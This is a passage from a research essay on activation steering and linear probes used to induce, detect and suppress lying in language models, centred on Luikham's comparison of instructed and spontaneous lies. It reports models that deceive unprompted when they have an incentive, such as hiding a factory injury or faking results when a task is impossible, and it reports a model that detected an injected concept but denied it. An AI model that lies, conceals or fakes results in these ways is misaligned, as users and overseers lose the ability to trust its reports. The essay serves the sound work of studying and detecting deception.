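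Akar notes that a text can match the target activations closely and still fail to produce the behaviour. For refusal, the text was better than the vector at getting the model to avoid phrases such as "I cannot help with that", but much worse at getting it to give a harmful answer. A text that imitated a dishonesty vector might likewise get the model to say "Sydney" without reproducing whatever made the steered answer a lie, if it was a lie.

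Akar tested only German and refusal, so we can't infer from these results how well the method would work for lying. Lying would be a natural next test, partly because Huan and colleagues found that Llama rehearses its lies at the same template tokens that Akar's method tries to match. The text that the search produces could also be informative. Optimised tokens are usually gibberish, but Akar had another model rewrite them as readable text halfway through the search, and for German this improved the results. If the text for a dishonesty vector came out as "give a wrong answer" or "you are in a story", that would be a clue to what the vector represents, though the rewriting model might have added a meaning that the original tokens lacked.

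### Straight lines and curved paths

Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, but natural activations may lie along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in the order of the week.

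If the loop is a circle of radius 1 with the days evenly spaced, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre. That point is nearly the same distance from every day, so it doesn't clearly represent any of them. The path around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along each kind of path. On the curved path, the most likely answer moved steadily from one day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes words that weren't days became more likely than any day. To measure this, they compared each steered set of answer probabilities $p$ with the nearest natural set $q$, using the distance

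$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. Averaged over a whole path, the distance was 0.93 for straight steering and 0.34 for curved steering. Months, letters and people's ages gave similar results, and across the four tasks curved paths stayed about 2.8 times closer to natural outputs.

Their other tasks, moving around a grid of words and predicting the position of a toy car, did not test lying either. Tuesday and Wednesday come between Monday and Thursday, but it is unclear what, if anything, comes between telling the truth and lying, or why an experimenter would want to stop there. In their straight-line experiments, both ends of the path were averages of natural activations and only the points between them were unnatural. An experimenter who adds a dishonesty vector to the activations on a new prompt has no guarantee that even the endpoint is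 natural.

The reversal that Yang and Buzsaki found in the middle layers shows how the end point could go wrong. Let the first of two numbers represent whether the prompt asks for a lie, and the second whether the model is about to say "True" (1) or "False" (−1):

| Statement | Honest run | Lying run | Honest run plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (0, 1) | (4, −1) | (4, 1) |
| False | (0, −1) | (4, 1) | (4, −1) |

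The mean difference between the lying and honest runs is (4, 0). Adding it to the honest runs makes the averages match, but puts each statement where the other one belongs, so the model is still about to answer correctly. No single vector can fix this, because it moves both statements by the same amount and lying requires them to swap places. Steering at an earlier layer could still work if changing the first number causes later layers to make the swap. The steered model would then be using some of the mechanisms it ordinarily uses to lie, which is what experimenters hope for.

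Curved steering requires the experimenter to know the shape of the curve in advance. Oozeer and colleagues tried to learn the shape automatically, with mixed results. On the same four tasks, their method reliably reached the intended answer. It followed more natural paths than the alternatives for days and months, but not for letters and ages.

### When a probe measures only the edit

Many experimenters check a steered state by applying a lie-detecting probe to it, which can be circular. Suppose a probe scores an activation $h$ by its component along a direction $w$ of length 1. Honest answers score 1 on average, lies score 5, and anything above 3 counts as a lie. The experimenter now adds 4 units of the same direction to an honest activation:

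$$w \cdot (h + 4w) = w \cdot h + 4 = 1 + 4 = 5$$

The probe registers a typical lie, but it would do so even if the edit had no effect on the later layers and the model answered "Canberra".

An independent probe, trained on different examples, reduces the problem but may not remove it. If its direction $u$ also has length 1 and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to $w$, the same edit raises its score by $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. Only a rise beyond 2 could reflect anything the model did, and no such rise can occur at the layer of the edit because the model hasn't yet processed the added vector.

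The experimenter therefore has to look at later layers and subtract the part of the edit that the residual stream carries forward. Suppose the added vector raises the probe score by 4 points, and the original probe direction still works ten layers later. If the score there is 7 points higher than without steering, the later layers contributed the other 3. If it is only 1 point higher, they cancelled most of the edit. This arithmetic is approximate for probes that rescale activations first, and it gets harder when the experimenter steers many layers, since each adds its own contribution to the score.

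Behaviour is a better measure because the vector can change it only through the rest of the model. This is especially true of a task such as planning the trip to parliament, which involves more than one word.

Random vectors of equal length help to show whether a behavioural effect is specific to the direction, as they did for Luikham's fabrication direction in Llama-3.1-70B, but they are useless as a check on the probe. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 4 typically changes the probe's score by only about $4/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.06$. The steering vector would change it by much more, even if it had no further effect on the model.

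Azizi and colleagues' results suggest that random vectors may also be too weak a control for behaviour. On average, a random vector in Llama would have about 0.4% of its squared length in the 15 most sensitive directions, compared with 1–5% for a typical steering vector, so vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. A stricter control would use the same pairs of prompts but swap the "lie" and "truth" labels in a random half of them, then scale the resulting mean difference to the length of the original. This vector would contain the ordinary variation between prompts but little of what the lying prompts have in common, because most of that would cancel out.

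### Whether models notice the edit

A model may also be able to tell that something has disturbed it. In late 2025, Jack Lindsey introduced a test called concept injection, in which the experimenter adds a concept's vector to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed concepts from every category tested, including abstract ones such as betrayal.

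The model was less sensitive to random vectors than to concept vectors. It detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Concept vectors worked best at strength 2. The words it reported for random vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. It may have detected a disturbance without being able to identify it.

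Some open models also seem to detect injections into their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and traces the ability to two groups of features. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that make the model answer "No" by default. Models that had only been pretrained lacked this circuit.

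A model can also detect an injection and deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its residual stream. These signs faded in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the rate at which it reported injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

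Sceptics doubt that these answers show self-knowledge. A strong injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by also asking injected models unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet the criteria for introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* presents evidence against a simple version of the "yes"-bias explanation, in which certain vectors happen to point towards affirmative answers.

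*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this work and repeats the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. Outsiders can't properly test the leading companies' own models, which are the most promising candidates for introspection. It is therefore premature to assume that a typical open model can detect when someone is steering it.

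If a model did notice the edit, it might resist the push towards "Sydney", making the experiment seem to fail. It might infer from the edit that someone is testing it and play along, which would bring back the role-playing that steering was supposed to avoid. Or it might confess to lying merely because it detects something odd in its processing.

Steering artifacts can undermine lie detectors even if models have no self-knowledge. A detector trained to distinguish steered lies from unsteered honest answers can succeed by recognising any trace of the edit, such as activity in features that respond to many kinds of disturbance. It would do very well in laboratory tests but could miss every spontaneous lie. To check for this, an experimenter could add an unrelated vector of similar strength, such as one for the ocean, while the model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital. If the detector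 still classifies the answer as a lie, it has learned to detect steering rather than lying.

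## How induced lies compare with lies models tell unprompted

Studying induced lies can help researchers understand spontaneous ones only if the two have something in common inside the model. Luikham's experiments on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct provide the most direct evidence, which is mixed. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lying overlap, and each can cause or suppress lies in the other setting. But the vector that induces fabrication best comes from a point in the text where the two kinds of lie have almost nothing in common. That vector may work partly by having the same effect as an instruction to lie.

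### What a comparison needs

Models lie far more often when instructed to. In one condition of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived 9% of the time when deception was useful but not instructed, and 88% of the time when it was instructed. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53% and 86%. When lying without instructions, the models also used a narrower range of methods, with less coercion and fewer invented policies.

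To compare the two kinds of lie inside a model, researchers need spontaneous lies, honest answers given under the same kind of temptation, and a direction for each kind of lie:

$$v_{\text{inst}} = \bar h_{\text{ordered to deceive}} - \bar h_{\text{ordered to be honest}}$$

$$v_{\text{spon}} = \bar h_{\text{tempted, deceived}} - \bar h_{\text{tempted, stayed honest}}$$

Both terms in the second line include the temptation, so it should mostly cancel. Researchers can then measure the angle between the directions, test whether a probe trained on one kind of lie detects the other, and add each direction to the model's activations on prompts of the other kind. They should run the last two tests both ways, because a probe that detects only an instruction to deceive would identify instructed lies perfectly but fail on spontaneous ones.

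Luikham ran all of these tests. Every system prompt states a fact that the user then asks about, so a false answer can't be due to ignorance. In one instructed scenario, the model runs a fleet of delivery vehicles, one of which needed remote help to finish a job, and the prompt tells the model to answer honestly, fabricate or omit the fact. In one spontaneous scenario, the prompt doesn't tell the model to lie. The model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard injured a worker, and reporting this would bring heavy fines.

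An omission need not involve any false statement, so the results for fabrication say more about lying.

The direction for instructed lies isolates lying better than the direction for spontaneous lies. Luikham ran each instructed scenario with both an honest and a deceptive order. For spontaneous lies, the model always picked the most probable next token, so it gave only one answer to each prompt. The spontaneous direction therefore comes from comparing different scenarios, and may partly reflect differences between them, such as that between a factory accident and a late delivery.

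### How much the directions overlap

The cosine similarity of 0.52 between the two fabrication directions was measured on the answer tokens at layer 35. For omission it was 0.44. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, about 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. The overlap is far too large to be chance, but most of each vector is specific to its setting. When Luikham removed the direction that separates the two settings in general, the cosines rose, so some of the difference comes from the prompts and has little to do with deception.

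The overlap nearly disappeared at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, where the cosine was 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission.

### Detecting one kind of lie with a probe for the other

Luikham's probes transferred well in both directions, though not equally well:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, answer tokens | Instructed lies, answer tokens | 1.00 |
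| Spontaneous lies, answer tokens | Instructed lies, answer tokens | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous lies, answer tokens | Spontaneous lies, answer tokens | 0.93 |
| Instructed lies, last prompt token | Spontaneous lies, answer tokens | 0.89 |
| Spontaneous lies, last prompt token | Spontaneous lies, last prompt token | 0.53 |

Most of the gap between 0.98 and 0.89 comes from spontaneous lies being harder to detect, rather than from any advantage of training on them. Even a probe trained on spontaneous lies scores only 0.93 on them. Compared with a probe trained on the kind of lie being tested, the probe that scores 0.98 loses only 0.02, and the one that scores 0.89 loses only 0.04.

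The asymmetry is much clearer when the probe must also classify the type of deception. A probe trained on spontaneous answers correctly classified every instructed fabrication and 92% of instructed omissions. A probe trained on instructed answers correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but nearly all honest answers. It evidently labelled many spontaneous lies as honest. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns them generalises better. Luikham also suggests that the noisier labels on spontaneous lies kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting.

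Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues ran the best-known earlier test of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They tested the Apollo probe, which is trained on instructed honesty and deception, on cases where the model deceived without being told to, for example to conceal insider trading. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones.

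Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should also come from averaged scores. The code instead set it from individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless answers. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive answers caught on the role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. That is still considerable transfer, but playing a character is not the best example of a model deceiving for its own reasons, and the same kind of probe did badly on models trained to lie.

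Other results are less encouraging. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instructed honesty and dishonesty at the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and on insider trading it rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. A badly placed threshold explains only part of this failure. When the detector had to pick the deceptive answer from a pair written for the same example, which requires no threshold, it scored at least 0.90 on instructed lies but between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous ones (guessing gives 0.5).

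The missed lies were subtle, which may explain the conflict with Luikham's 0.89. Luikham kept only spontaneous answers in which one type of deception clearly dominated, and clear cases are probably easier to detect. The probe that did best in Luikham's tests may do much worse on the vague half-truths that a deployed model is more likely to tell.

### Causing one kind of lie with the other's direction

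Luikham added each direction at layers 19 to 32 while the model answered, and a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each answer for deception from 0 to 100. These are the average scores at a strength of 1.0, using directions from the last prompt token:

| Prompt | Type | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Six random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
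| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
| Order to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Order to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 |

Both directions induced deception on both kinds of prompt, and random directions had almost no effect. The answers stayed mostly coherent. With the instructed direction and an incentive to deceive, the judge gave them 97 out of 100 for coherence. This is much stronger evidence of induced lying than most steering experiments have produced. Nyoma's attempt on a far smaller model, for example, yielded no plausible falsehoods.

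The instructed direction was much better at inducing fabrication, but the spontaneous direction was better at inducing omission on the incentive prompts. Those prompts already led the model to omit a good deal without steering, so both directions strengthened an existing tendency. For fabrication, the model had mostly told the truth before steering changed its behavior.

Subtracting each direction also reduced deception in the other setting. When the model was told to fabricate, subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered the score from 92.8 to 37.8, and subtracting the instructed direction lowered it to 6.9. On the incentive prompts, omission fell from 49.7 to 17.4 with the instructed direction subtracted and to 14.0 with the spontaneous one.

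In the few scenarios that had produced spontaneous fabrications, subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2% of the answers honest, compared with 96.6% for the instructed direction and 35% for random directions. The first two percentages are consistent with 25 and 28 of 29 scenarios, a difference of three answers.

Despite that 35%, random directions hardly changed the average fabrication score over all the scenarios, so they must have created some new fabrications while removing old ones. Many of the removed fabrications were probably borderline cases that any small disturbance could tip either way.

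### The best vector comes from an unlikely place

Directions from the last prompt token generally steered better than directions from the answer, and did less damage to ordinary text. This is odd because the two kinds of lie look least alike at that token. A vector taken from there can make the model lie, even though a linear probe at the same token scored only 0.53 at predicting spontaneous lies, little better than chance.

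Timing may explain part of the difference between induced and unprompted lies. A model told to lie can prepare the lie before it writes its first word, whereas one that only has an incentive to lie may not settle on a lie until it is writing. In Merrill and Srivastava's reasoning models, which had an incentive to deceive but were not told to, the sentence that committed a model to deception came on average 57% to 67% of the way through its reasoning.

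Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, found a similar build-up over longer tasks. They gave Qwen3-14B agents tasks that a broken tool or a missing file made impossible, then compared agents that admitted the problem with agents that faked a result. Their detectors averaged 51.2% at predicting which agents would deceive from the first step alone, where chance is 50%. After ten steps, all before any visible deception, the average had risen to 80.0%.

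Timing could explain why spontaneous lies are hard to detect at the last prompt token, but not why the instructed vector from that token is so effective. The vector may insert something like an order to lie. Luikham does not propose this explanation, which is an inference from the pattern of results.

The way the vector is built makes this plausible. The two prompts in each instructed pair share the scenario and the question and differ only in the instruction they give the model. The activations are taken before the model writes anything, so any difference between them must come from reading that instruction. Adding the average difference therefore moves the model towards the state it would be in if the prompt had told it to deceive.

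Two patterns in the scores support this reading. An order to fabricate should work whether or not the model has anything to gain, and the instructed direction's score was nearly as high without an incentive (78.3) as with one (84.8). The spontaneous direction's score was about half as high without an incentive (22.4) as with one (45.9). However, the prompts without an incentive also ordered the model to be honest, so these differences may not be due to the incentive alone.

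The second pattern is that the direction from instructed lies has a large advantage on the incentive prompts only when it is taken from the end of the prompt, where the model has just read the instruction to lie. In Luikham's appendix, when directions were taken from the answer tokens instead, the one from instructed lies raised fabrication to 41.0 and the one from spontaneous lies raised it to 40.8.

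Luikham's explanation is that instructed deception is more explicit and "loud" in the model's activations, so its direction has a larger effect. "Loud" could mean that the instructed direction contains less noise, since the spontaneous direction also includes differences between scenarios and mistakes by the judge. Luikham rescaled the directions before adding them, so a longer vector can't explain the larger effect, but after rescaling, the noise takes up length that would otherwise go to deception.

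Adding more of the spontaneous direction did not help, which suggests that noise was not its only problem. Raising its strength to 1.5 lowered its fabrication score on the incentive prompts from 45.9 to 29.0 and its coherence score to 68. The instructed direction reached a fabrication score of 61.4 at a strength of only 0.5. Noise could still account for part of the gap between the two directions, since adding more of a noisy vector also disturbs the model more.

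Some results fit the inserted-order reading less well. The spontaneous direction contains no order to deceive, yet it induced a lot of fabrication and was the best at inducing omission, so an order is not the only thing that can make this model deceive. The probe that detected spontaneous lies with an accuracy of 0.89 was trained on the last token of instructed prompts. The order's effect on the activations at that token must therefore have something in common with the activations while the model tells a spontaneous lie.

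That last objection is weaker at the layers used for steering. The 0.89 comes from layer 35. The same kind of probe did no better than chance on spontaneous lies at layers 20 and 25, which are within the range where Luikham added the vectors, and it reached only 0.64 at layer 30. The vector could therefore act as an order in the middle layers and trigger processing that resembles ordinary lying in later ones. If so, the inserted-order reading and the shared-mechanism reading would both be partly right.

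Several experiments could help to decide:

- **Remove the incentive without adding an order to be honest.** If reporting the factory accident no longer brings a fine, a vector that acts as an order should induce about as many fabrications as before. One that strengthens the model's response to temptation should induce fewer.
- **Ask the steered model what its instructions were.** If the vector resembles an order, the model may report having been told to deceive. It might also invent this to explain its own answer, so the test would need a comparison with unsteered false answers written into its reply.
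- **Make the instructed direction equally noisy.** Luikham could build it from mismatched scenarios and swap some of the labels. If it still raised fabrication to around 85, noise would not explain the gap.
- **Use a harmless order.** The control order suggested for Huan and colleagues' attention heads, to name a country's largest city when asked for its capital, could also supply a vector. If that vector caused fabrications about factory accidents, the effect would come from following unusual orders in general.

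I think the inserted-order reading is the more likely explanation for most of the instructed direction's advantage in fabrication.

### Removing lies that nobody ordered

More studies have tried to remove uninstructed lies than to induce them. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) derived an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction. The researchers then steered Llama 3.3 70B only at tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a threshold.

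On MASK, steering raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with one version of the method and to 75.5% with another. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* reports smaller gains on the same benchmark, such as from 20.8 to 38.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. In that paper, steering a single layer made two Qwen models less honest. But MASK is a doubtful test of spontaneous lying, because its prompts put heavy pressure on the model and Herbster and colleagues themselves describe the resulting dishonesty as instructed.

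Their experiment with *Among Us* is a better test. In this game, impostors hide among a crew, and to win they all but have to lie about what they have done, but no prompt has to dictate what they say. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the first version and to 80% with the second. The 80% is the safer figure because the first version also damaged Llama's general abilities, and an impostor that plays badly loses whether or not it is honest.

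Li and colleagues built their steering direction from cases of deception that the model had not been instructed to commit. They steered only the agents their detector flagged as likely to deceive, and 56% of the selected deceptive runs ended honestly.

The closest thing to a partial replication of Luikham's work is *Caught and Corrected*, a post by Glover, the founder of a robotics company. Glover used 48 scenarios in which a model had a reason to hide bad news, and computed a direction from its deceptive and honest answers. When Glover added an order to keep the problem hidden, three Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B answered honestly at most 7% of the time. Steering away from deception raised this to between 77% and 99%, depending on the model. When the prompt asked for honesty instead, the rate was at most 11%.

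A direction from uninstructed deception thus overrode an order to deceive, as in Luikham's experiment but in a second family of models. Glover also found no signal at the last prompt token. This adds little to Luikham's result, because Glover compared honest and deceptive answers within the same scenario, and answers to the same prompt start from nearly the same activations.

One of Glover's examples suggests that the vector may push the model to exaggerate bad news as well as admit it. The model played a salesperson answering a customer about a battery that loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. When steered, it said that the battery "degrades completely" and was "unfixable", and the grader scored this as fully honest. Steering the model while it sells a battery with no defect would show whether it invents one.

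Successful suppression is weaker evidence than successful induction for a more general reason. To lie in one of these scenarios, a model has to take on its role, respond to the incentive, hold back the true answer and produce a plausible false one. Interfering with any of these steps can restore the true answer the model would normally give. Very few disturbances will produce a fluent and specific lie by accident. Random vectors removed about a third of Luikham's spontaneous fabrications, but they did not raise the average fabrication score on the incentive prompts above 11.8 at any strength. An honesty vector could therefore work by making the model less absorbed in its role, without affecting anything specific to lying.

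Inducing deception doesn't establish the mechanism behind it either. In the steering test by Al Zami and colleagues, the direction made from deceptive and honest characters lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average disclosure score across 27 scenarios from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means full disclosure. Two random directions had no such effect. But the steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have changed how the model spoke and caused the concealment only as a by-product.

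### How far the central study can be trusted

Of these studies, only Luikham's tests geometry, detection and causation in both directions, and it covers a single model. Another model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the scenarios, and Luikham did not check how realistic they are. If the tested model identifies the factory accident as an exercise, the threat of a fine may act as a hint about what to write. The "spontaneous" lies would then be closer to instructed ones, and the overlap between the two directions would overstate how much instructed lies have in common with lies in real use.

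The judge is a smaller concern. On 120 hand-rated answers, it agreed with the human rater on whether an answer was deceptive 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. Agreement fell to 73% at the highest steering strength, where the text was often garbled. The judge sometimes counted missing details as omissions even when the user didn't need them, which would inflate the omission scores. It also rated damaged text too highly. Among answers it had marked down for coherence, its average rating was about 50, while the human's was about 24.

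All these comparisons involve the directions rather than the steered lies themselves, which is their largest gap. Luikham did not apply the probes to steered answers, and apparently nobody else has compared steered lies with spontaneous ones inside the same model. With Luikham's materials, one could steer the model on the incentive prompts, record its activations as it fabricates, subtract the steering vector's contribution, and check whether, in the layers after the edit, the result is closer to instructed or spontaneous fabrications.
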